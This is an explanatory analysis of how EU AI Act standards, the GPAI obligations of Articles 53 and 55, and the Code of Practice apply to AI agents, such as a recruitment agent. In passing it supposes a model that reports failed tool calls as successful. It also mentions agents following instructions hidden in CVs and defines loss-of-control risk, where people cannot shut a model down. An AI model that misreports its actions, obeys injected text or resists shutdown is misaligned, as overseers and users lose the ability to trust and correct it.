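JTC 21 originally planned for prEN 18229-1 to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but the title of the July 2026 edition mentions only logging. M/613 still requires standards for transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14), so JTC 21 has to cover them in prEN 18229-1 or in another document. Agent providers have reason to follow where it covers human oversight, because they need more detail on that requirement than on any other.

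### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 applies to the organisation that provides an AI system. The free extract from the October 2025 enquiry draft outlines what the standard requires, though JTC 21 may have changed details before publication. The provider must first determine which systems the quality management system covers and which legal requirements apply to them, then document a strategy for meeting each requirement. Further clauses cover staff competence, design, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after release and serious incidents.

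The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, which also covers customer expectations. Under EN 18286, a recruitment agent that discriminated against older applicants would be of poor quality even if it filled vacancies in a day and recruiters were very satisfied with it.

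An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system may affect. The draft also suggests consulting them, or organisations that represent them, when verifying the measures against these risks, and lists tests in real-world conditions and reviews by independent experts as other options. The software company could, for example, ask an organisation for disabled people to examine how the agent treats CVs with long gaps.

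The presumption covers only the provisions of the Act that are matched to the standard's clauses in Annex ZA, a table at the end of the standard. Under M/613, the standard is meant to cover Article 17, on quality management systems, comprehensively. Technical documentation (Article 11) has no separate area in M/613 and is meant to be covered by other standards, "particularly" the one on quality management. The company should therefore check whether the final Annex ZA also includes Article 11.

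The legal basis for a presumption of conformity with Article 17 is not entirely clear. Article 40(1) grants a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15) and for the obligations of GPAI model providers, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The AI Omnibus did not change Article 40(1), but it added text to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for both sections. An authority will probably accept EN 18286 as sufficient for Article 17, though a strict reader of Article 40(1) could object.

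### Why one standard is not enough

EN 18286 helps show that a company tests, documents and corrects its products in an orderly way. But a company can have an excellent procedure for testing accuracy and still build an agent that ranks job applicants badly. The standard does not specify how accurate the ranking must be, what the logs must contain or when a recruiter must approve a rejection, so most of the high-risk requirements still lack a presumption of conformity.

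JTC 21 could not have solved this by adding a clause directing providers to follow the risk-management standard. Under M/613, a clause that only refers to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirements addressed there. Otherwise, a provider could claim a presumption of conformity with Article 9 based on a draft the Commission had never assessed.

The standards depend on each other. The risk assessment helps determine how much human oversight an agent needs, and that oversight depends on what the logs record. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 also took its definitions of risk, harm and fundamental rights from prEN 18228, then still a working draft. If JTC 21 changes those definitions, it may have to revise EN 18286 so that a provider does not assess the same danger under two meanings of "risk".

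The AI Omnibus extended the simplified quality management system under Article 63 from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized enterprises. The software company may save work by using the simplified system, but if the company applies only parts of EN 18286, it gets a presumption of conformity only for the requirements those parts cover.

### ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption

Many companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Certification gives no presumption of conformity with the Act because the European Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission says it requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system in Article 17.

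ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation manage AI according to objectives and risk criteria that it largely sets itself, but Article 17 requires a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. A company that supplies an AI agent to a retailer could meet its own customer satisfaction target and pass its ISO audit without having assessed whether the agent discriminates.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful because the draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that compares the two standards' clauses. Where the clauses match, a certified company can reuse its training records, internal audits and document controls. M/613 also allows JTC 21 to base harmonised standards on international ones, provided they are compatible with the Act.

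### What providers can do in the meantime

Article 17(1)(e) expects providers to have their own means of compliance wherever harmonised standards are missing or incomplete. The draft of EN 18286 lists four possibilities, which a provider can combine:

- harmonised standards that the Official Journal has cited
- common specifications that the Commission has adopted
- other standards
- other technical specifications or solutions, including ones the provider develops itself

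For the retailer's agent, the software company could write its own logging specification, then ask someone who had not worked on the agent to reconstruct fifty rejections from their logs. If that person failed in eight cases, the company would know what to improve, and its records would give an authority more evidence than a statement that the logs were adequate.

The public enquiry drafts can help with such a specification, but they can still change, and each carries a cover warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. The company should record which version it used and compare it with the final text later.

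Common specifications are the Act's fallback, and the Commission can adopt them under Article 41 if two conditions are met. First, it must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, ignored the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, there must be no cited standard for the requirement and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, so the first condition is met. The second is open to dispute because several drafts are in or past their enquiry. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications so far.

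Common specifications would give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard but put more pressure on providers, because a provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission would also have to repeal them once it cited a harmonised standard for the same requirements, so companies might have to adapt twice within a year or two.

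Article 42 adds two narrower presumptions of conformity. Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to meet Article 10(4) if its provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting where customers will use it. This is hard to apply to an agent built on a licensed language model, because the software company can test the agent on realistic Dutch CVs, for example, but doesn't control the model's training. Under Article 42(2), a system certified under a European cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them.

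### Cybersecurity through the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Omnibus added a third paragraph to Article 42 for high-risk AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), which sets security rules for products with digital elements. These systems count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if they fulfil the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Union explains that the Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and that the AI Omnibus repeated it to make it more visible.

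Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act sets three conditions. The product must meet that law's essential security requirements, and so must the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities. The declaration of conformity must also show that the product achieves the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The software company's declaration would therefore have to cover attacks on the AI itself, such as instructions hidden in a CV, as well as secure passwords and regular updates.

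This route saves a provider from proving the same thing twice, but it does not cover accuracy or robustness. Some agents cannot use it because the Cyber Resilience Act covers software products and the remote processing they depend on, but generally not services that customers use only through a website. If the retailer opens the agent in a browser and installs nothing, the software company will probably have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

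Most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027, only nine days after the high-risk rules for recruitment agents. Its standards are at an early stage too. CEN and CENELEC published their first on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. M/613 requires JTC 21 to take that law's security requirements into account in the AI cybersecurity standard, which should reduce duplication once both sets of standards are complete.

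### Delegation, memory and newly discovered tools

Even when finished, the AI standards may leave gaps where one agent delegates work to another, keeps memory between sessions or discovers tools while it runs. M/613 requires JTC 21 to consider systems that continue to learn after release, but it does not mention agents, tools or memory. The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which M/613 defines as consolidated findings that practitioners accept as good practice. Few validated methods exist for evaluating multi-agent systems, so JTC 21 has little accepted practice to include in the standards.

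The standards probably lack enough detail on memory. The draft of EN 18286 has a clause on changes to AI systems, but providers would need a more specific test than a general procedure to decide whether the agent's stored note about career gaps counts as a change.

Tool discovery conflicts with the way companies manage suppliers. The draft has a clause on the supply chain, but a company can check a supplier only if it knows who the supplier is. When an agent connects to a service it found by itself, nobody has checked the supplier. This may not be a gap, though, since the provider can block unapproved tools.

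Actions are harder to trace when agents delegate tasks. Suppose the retailer's agent sends foreign CVs to another company's translation agent, which passes some of them to a third company's agent. Even if each company kept complete logs of its own system, an investigator might be unable to match the entries. A logging standard could solve this by requiring agents to pass along an identifier with each task, but only if all three companies used it. The translation agents are probably not high-risk on their own, so their providers may have no reason to follow the standard.

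A standard could also overstate its coverage. M/613 requires each standard to list the legal requirements it leaves uncovered, but the list is organised by article of the Act and need not distinguish between kinds of technology. JTC 21 could therefore write the logging standard with simple CV-scoring software in mind and still present Article 12 as fully covered. An agent provider that followed the standard would then be presumed to comply with Article 12 even if its logs did not show how a decision came about, and an authority would have to rebut that presumption. An openly stated gap would be less harmful, because the provider would know that it needed its own solution.

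### Agents that their providers assess themselves

For most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control. The provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, following the three steps in Annex VI:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
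3. It verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

EN 18286 already supports the first step. The missing standards matter most in the second, because the software company has to decide whether its own evidence on accuracy, oversight and security is good enough. If it concludes that the agent complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database.

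The company may use internal control whether or not it follows any harmonised standard. JTC 21's delay therefore does not allow it to postpone its assessment beyond December 2027 or require it to hire an auditor.

Self-assessment has a weakness, since the company that wants to sell the agent also decides whether it is fit for sale. Recital 125 of the Act justifies this by citing professional certifiers' limited experience with such systems, and restricts outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The argument was stronger when few people knew how to test language models, but it still has some force, because an auditor without a recognised test for human oversight might add little beyond cost. For now, how well self-assessment works depends largely on whether national authorities ask for the documentation.

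### Biometric agents

Standards can change the assessment procedure for the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III. One such system is a customer-service agent that infers from callers' voices how angry they are and offers refunds accordingly. The workplace ban on inferring emotions does not cover customers, but inferring their emotions is high-risk.

Under Article 43(1), the provider of such an agent may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show compliance with the high-risk requirements. Otherwise, including when the relevant standards do not exist or the provider follows them only in part, it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part.

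EN 18286 alone does not allow providers of the biometric agents in point 1 of Annex III to use internal control, because it leaves most of the high-risk requirements uncovered. If JTC 21 did not finish the other standards by December 2027, and the Commission adopted no common specifications, every new agent of this kind would need a notified body. Its provider would then have to spend more money and time, whereas the provider of a recruitment agent would only have a weaker legal position.

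The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. It can require further tests or run them itself, and it can access the training and testing data where necessary. Its certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years and can be renewed after a reassessment. For a system intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

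### Agents in regulated products

The manufacturer of a medical device or lift that contains an agent follows the assessment procedure in the law that governs the product. Article 43(3) adds the high-risk requirements and an assessment of the quality management system to that procedure. The manufacturer therefore goes through a single procedure, even if the system also falls under Annex III.

Toy law, like some other product laws, lets manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. If a toy contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, so EN 18286 alone is not enough. For example, the maker of a talking toy could follow every toy standard and still need a notified body because the standard on robustness was missing.

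To bring the two sets of standards closer together, the AI Omnibus adds a requirement to Article 40(2) that the Commission request standards or similar documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their product law jointly. Machinery now has its own AI rules. Until there are cited standards or common specifications for high-risk AI under machinery law, a system that follows the AI Act's standards or common specifications will also have a presumption of conformity under machinery law.

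There must also be enough notified bodies. Those already designated under a product law may assess AI systems under that law if the authorities have checked their independence, competence and internal expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, their power to assess AI systems lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end half a year before the high-risk rules apply to products. But Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying, and its wording takes precedence over the recital, so a body that applies on time can probably continue.

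A notified body must also be designated for the type of technology it assesses, and the codes in Annex XIV are ambiguous for agents. An agent built on a language model fits the code for generative AI systems, but the code that names agentic AI applies only to technologies that no other code covers. Until the authorities clarify this, a manufacturer would be safest choosing a body designated under both codes, because a body that can test generated text may not be able to test what an agent does with its tools.

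## What Article 53 requires of every general-purpose model provider

The software company did not make the language model, which is the most important part of the retailer's agent, so it doesn't know how the developer trained the model or which weaknesses the developer found in testing. Article 53 obliges the model's provider to share some of this information. It applies to every provider of a GPAI model, whether or not anyone builds a high-risk system on the model.

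### When a model counts as general-purpose

Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" but does not explain how to measure it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test that developers can apply more easily. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers.
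- It can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with one billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose this threshold because recital 98 of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. It raised the figure to this level after a public consultation because the models below 10^23 FLOP in its draft were research projects by universities and non-profits.

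The test is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. If the meeting version of the office assistant uses one model to transcribe speech and another to write the summaries, only the second falls under Chapter V. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This exception could matter more if developers learn to build capable models with less computation, but most language models that can run an agent today were probably trained with well over 10^23 FLOP.

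Article 53 still applies to a developer that sells finished agents but does not release the underlying model. According to the guidelines, a model also counts as on the market if its developer builds it into an app for EU customers, or uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others.

BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) dates the formal adoption of the guidelines to November 2025. The Commission does not appear to have revised them since. The AI Office has addressed individual questions, such as those on fine-tuning and energy use, in a separate document, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises.

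### Four duties

Article 53(1) gives providers four duties, each with a different audience.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, point (a) | The AI Office and, through it, national authorities | A file with at least the contents listed in Annex XI, on request |
| Information for system providers, point (b) | Companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems | Documents with at least the contents listed in Annex XII |
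| Copyright policy, point (c) | No fixed recipient | A policy that the provider puts into practice |
| Summary of training content, point (d) | The public | The AI Office's template |

The authorities get the most detailed information. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the technical documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and include the results of its evaluation. Annex XI also requires the model's architecture, its training data, the computation used and the energy consumed. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the qualification that the contents should be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

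According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities can ask the AI Office to request this information when they need it for their own supervision. An authority investigating the retailer's agent could therefore learn how the language model performed in its developer's tests. The software company that built the agent has no right to see the same file.

### What Annex XII tells an agent builder

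The software company receives a separate set of documents, which the model's provider must supply without waiting for a request. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents. The most useful for an agent builder are:

- the tasks the model is intended for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the licence and the acceptable use policy
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software
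- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of its data, and how the provider selected and prepared it

Some of these items affect the design of the retailer's agent. If the acceptable use policy forbids rejecting job applicants without human review, the company has to build in the recruiter's approval or choose another model. If the model accepts at most 200,000 tokens per request and an average CV takes up 1,000, the agent can't compare 500 applicants in one request. The company would have to divide them into batches and check that scores are comparable across batches.

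Annex XII contains much less about how well the model uses tools. A provider could satisfy the item on outside software just by describing the format of the model's tool requests. The list doesn't expressly require the provider to disclose how often the model chooses the wrong tool, makes up an email address or follows instructions hidden in a CV.

The same is true of long tasks. The maximum input size tells a reader how much text the model can take in, but not whether the model still follows the recruiter's instructions after 50 steps. No item requires evaluation results, although the provider must include them in the file for the authorities.

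Article 53(1)(b) requires the documents to contain the Annex XII items, and also to give system providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with the Act. Suppose the model's provider knows that the model often reports failed tool calls as successful. The software company needs this information for its risk assessment under Article 9, so the model's provider should not be able to withhold it merely because Annex XII has no heading for it.

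Article 53(1)(b) covers limitations, and a failure mode is surely a kind of limitation. A provider might still argue that the legislature asks for failures explicitly when it wants them. The AI Omnibus rewrote Article 25(2) so that when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", words that do not appear in Annex XII. The provider has a better argument where details would reveal trade secrets, which Article 53(1)(b) protects. It is unclear how much detail a "good understanding" requires.

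Even a very transparent provider could not tell the company everything it needs to know, because the provider does not know the company's tools. A model that handles calendars reliably may still make mistakes with an applicant database. The company therefore has to run its own tests on the agent, but it could test more efficiently if it knew where the model tends to fail.

Under Article 53(6), the Commission can amend Annex XII by delegated act to reflect technological developments. It could therefore add an item on tool use without a new law, but it does not appear to have done so.

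### Copyright policy and training summary

EU copyright law allows developers to copy works for automated analysis, known as text and data mining, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightholder has not reserved that use. A newspaper might reserve this use with a machine-readable notice on its website. Article 53(1)(c) requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting such reservations, but they do not have to publish it.

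Providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission says this should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Commission's template requires providers to list the main types of source, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped content, they list the most heavily used domains rather than individual works. A photographer could learn that a provider scraped the website that hosts her pictures, but not which pictures it used.

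The summary is less useful to an agent builder, but if nearly all the listed websites are in English, the software company has a reason to test the agent more thoroughly on Dutch CVs.

Providers of models released before August 2025 may be unable to reconstruct what data they used for training. The guidelines do not require them to retrain these models or make them "unlearn" material if that is impossible, the information no longer exists, or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

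### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of certain open-source models from the two documentation duties. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because a model's published weights reveal little about that data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, the provider must make the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model public. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission does not accept licences that permit only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. It allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

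The provider must not charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets this broadly. A provider loses the exemption if academics can use the model for free but companies have to pay, or if the model is available only on the provider's own website and that website shows paid advertisements. A provider can keep the exemption while selling optional support or extra tools, as long as the model itself remains freely available.

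If the software company builds its agent on an exempt model, it has no right to the Annex XII documents, but it may not lose much. The Commission expects the public usage information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and the technical means of integrating it. The company can also run the model on its own servers, test it as often as it likes and keep the same version for years, which avoids unannounced updates that could require a new conformity assessment. The main disadvantage is that Article 53 does not require the model's developer to explain anything the public information leaves out.

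### Providers outside the EU

Under Article 54, a provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a GPAI model on the market. The representative verifies that the provider has prepared the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to believe the provider is breaching its duties under the Act, it must end the mandate and inform the AI Office.

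The representative deals with authorities rather than customers, so the software company would still send its technical questions to the model's developer. Providers of open-source models that meet the conditions described above do not need a representative.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 53 sets out what providers must achieve but leaves much of the detail open. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code written by independent experts, describes specific measures for complying. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all GPAI model providers, while its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

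Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, in August 2025. The Commission later listed 28 full signatories, but a more recent list, from before an update in October 2026, has only 21. Eight companies are gone and one is new, and the list gives no reasons for the changes. The large developers among the signatories all remained, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in another way.

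Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of the Code's signatories. A company that builds an agent on one of their models has the same rights under Article 53 as any other, unless the open-source exemption applies, but it cannot rely on the Code's more specific commitments.

### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

The Transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form that combines the items from Annexes XI and XII. The form indicates which information is for the AI Office, which is for national authorities and which is for companies that build on the model. Signatories fill it in when they release a model, update it when the information changes and keep earlier versions for ten years.

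The most valuable commitment for agent builders is to provide more information on request. Signatories undertake to do this within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if a company needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The software company could ask, for example, how often the model followed hidden instructions in the provider's own tests. The provider may still refuse to disclose trade secrets.

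The company probably could not sue if the answer did not arrive, because the Code creates no legally binding obligations, as Paul, Weiss notes. It could still invoke Article 53(1)(b), which is binding. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on models.

Under the Copyright chapter, signatories undertake to:

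- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and implement it
- avoid bypassing paywalls and similar protections when they collect training data from the web
- exclude websites that EU courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers
- respect robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, and other suitable machine-readable reservations
- take measures against outputs that infringe copyright
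- name a contact for rightholders and deal with their complaints

The chapter's rules on collecting web content concern training. When the retailer's agent opens an applicant's profile, it reads the page for a single task, so these rules do not clearly apply. The software company should not assume that the model provider's signature covers what its agent copies from websites.

### Why the Code is weaker than a standard

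Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Standardisation request M/613 covers only high-risk systems, so providers will probably rely on the Code for some time.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate. Since the AI Omnibus, Article 56(6) has required the Commission to make this assessment, take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion and publish the result. The legislature also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU by implementing act, because codes have only limited legal effect. The July 2025 guidelines, which predate this change, still mention that power.

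If the AI Office considered a provider's Annex XII documents inadequate, following a cited standard that covers those documents would give the provider a presumption of conformity. The Code gives no such presumption, as the AI Omnibus confirms, so a signatory can use the Code as evidence but still has to show that it has met its obligations.

In practice, the Code probably offers more protection than this suggests, because the Commission would find it awkward to penalise a provider for following measures it had called adequate. The Commission also says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and may take their commitments into account when setting fines.

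Providers that do not sign the Code must explain how else they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the Code, so it serves as a benchmark for them too. They may also receive more requests for information.

A provider that signs the Code of Practice must still meet the duties in Article 53. If it completed every field of the Model Documentation Form but concealed a serious weakness in the model's tool use, it could breach Article 53(1)(b).

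## What Articles 51 and 55 add for models with systemic risk

Article 53 entitles the software company to information about the language model. Article 55 adds a requirement that the model's provider make the model safer if it is a "GPAI model with systemic risk". Article 3(65), reproduced on the *Article 55* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

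The European Commission says that only a few providers have models with systemic risk. The extra duties apply to those providers, not to a company that merely builds an agent with such a model.

### The training-compute threshold

Under Article 51(1), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Capabilities are hard to compare directly, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can change this threshold by delegated act, but the AI Omnibus left it unchanged.

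The approximation of six operations per parameter for each training token works here too, at least for large language models that use all their parameters for every token. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well above the threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same number of tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the threshold. But the provider might then train this smaller model to work as an agent, by having it attempt practice tasks with simulated tools and training it further on the most successful attempts. The table assumes that the attempts total 6 trillion tokens and that the provider keeps the best tenth. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because the model's parameters stay fixed.

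| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating the attempts | 2 × 100 billion × 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best tenth | 6 × 100 billion × 0.6 trillion | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.06 × 10^25 |

Training the model to use tools has brought its total computation above the threshold. The computation used for discarded attempts also counts, because the European Commission includes all the computation a provider needed to produce its private training data. A provider does not have to count computation used for safety evaluations, failed experiments or training a larger model that it distils into a smaller one.

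Providers can also estimate the figure from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, perform about 1.0 × 10^25 operations if they run at 40% of that speed for 30 days. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30%. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24, the true figure could therefore be almost 1.2 × 10^25, so a provider this close to the threshold has to keep checking.

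### Notification and rebuttal

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the model's training compute before the first large training run. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have to notify the Commission before training began. The provider of the smaller model would have to notify it once it knew that the tool training would take the total above 10^25.

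The provider may argue with its notification that the model, as an exception, presents no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with benchmark results and information on the model's architecture and expected tool use. The Commission expects the most advanced models to improve over time, and it considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train should therefore find this argument easier to make each year.

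A provider cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. A model that refuses to help with cyberattacks still has the underlying ability, and someone may find a way around the refusal. The European Commission treats safeguards as part of the risk management that Article 55 requires, not as a reason to exempt the model.

The extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, as they might if later training made the model much better at working without supervision.

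### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data and number of users. For agents, the most relevant criterion is the model's measured capabilities, including how autonomous it is, how readily it learns new tasks and which tools it has access to. The Commission says autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

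Designation matters because training computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A provider could distil a very capable model into a much smaller one that plans and uses tools almost as well. The smaller model might stay far below 10^25 FLOP because the larger model's training doesn't count towards its total.

The Commission has to find capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Tool access alone is unlikely to be enough, because even modest models can look up a date in a calendar. It is also unclear whose tools count. A web browser supplied by the model's provider clearly counts, but a connection to an applicant database that only one software company has built is weak evidence about the model in general.

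Another criterion in Annex XIII is the model's reach, which is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A popular model for office assistants could pass that number quickly, though the Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria.

A provider can ask the European Commission to reassess a designation only after six months and only for new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so an agent builder can check whether its supplier has the extra duties.

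### The four duties

Article 55(1) requires the provider to do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use
- track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities
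- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The word "development" includes risks that arise before release, although how much of a company's internal testing it covers became disputed in 2026. The cybersecurity duty is mainly to stop people from stealing or tampering with the model. Article 15(5) imposes a different duty, which requires the software company to protect its agent against instructions hidden in a CV.

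These duties are broad enough that two providers could interpret them very differently. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) breaks them down into the ten commitments of its Safety and Security chapter. As under Article 53, following the Code is only evidence of compliance and "cannot discharge a duty" (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

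### From framework to model report

A signatory writes two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risks in all its models, and the Model Report describes how the company applies the Framework to a particular model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Framework to the safety policies that leading developers already had, and the Model Report to the model cards they publish with new models.

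Suppose the provider of the language model wants to release a version that can operate a computer by itself, moving the cursor and typing. The provider must approve its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model (Measure 1.1). After release, it must review the Framework at least every twelve months (Measure 1.3).

The provider next identifies the risks that the model could pose. It compiles its own list under Measure 2.1, drawing on five broad types that range from risks to public health to risks to society as a whole. Whatever that list contains, it must also assess the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4:

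- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of important decision-makers.

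For each risk, the provider develops scenarios (Measure 2.2), such as criminals using the new version to break into hospital networks. It then gathers evidence from past incidents and interviews with experts (3.1), tests the model (3.2), sets out the steps that could lead to the harm (3.3) and estimates its probability and severity (3.4). The estimate may be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

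Measure 4.1 requires the provider to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model.

The provider might set its next tier for cyber offence at solving 50% of a set of realistic hacking tasks. The new version solves 42% in the provider's tests. If customers got earlier models to score 10 percentage points higher than the provider's own testers did, a sensible margin would be 10 points, which brings the new version to 52%, above the limit. The provider would then have to treat the model as if it had reached the higher tier.

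If a risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment (Measure 4.2). It could train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or initially give access only to customers it has vetted (Measure 5.1).

The weak point of this procedure is that the provider sets its own limits. The Code requires the provider to justify them but sets no maximum risk, much as Article 9 lets a system's provider judge which remaining risk is acceptable. A company under commercial pressure could choose a lenient tier and stay within it.

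The Model Report is therefore important because it lets the AI Office examine the provider's reasoning. The report must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable (Measure 7.2). It must also include the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples from each (Measure 7.3). For an agent, a sample can be the full series of steps the model took, which may show that it reached a correct result in an alarming way.

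Providers must normally give the AI Office the report by the time they place the model on the market (7.7). The Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the provider acts in good faith and immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

Some models get lighter treatment because they closely resemble a model whose risks the provider already considers acceptable. Under Appendix 2.2, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A version that can operate a computer would probably not qualify, even if it answered exam questions no better than its predecessor.

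### Where agents enter the Code

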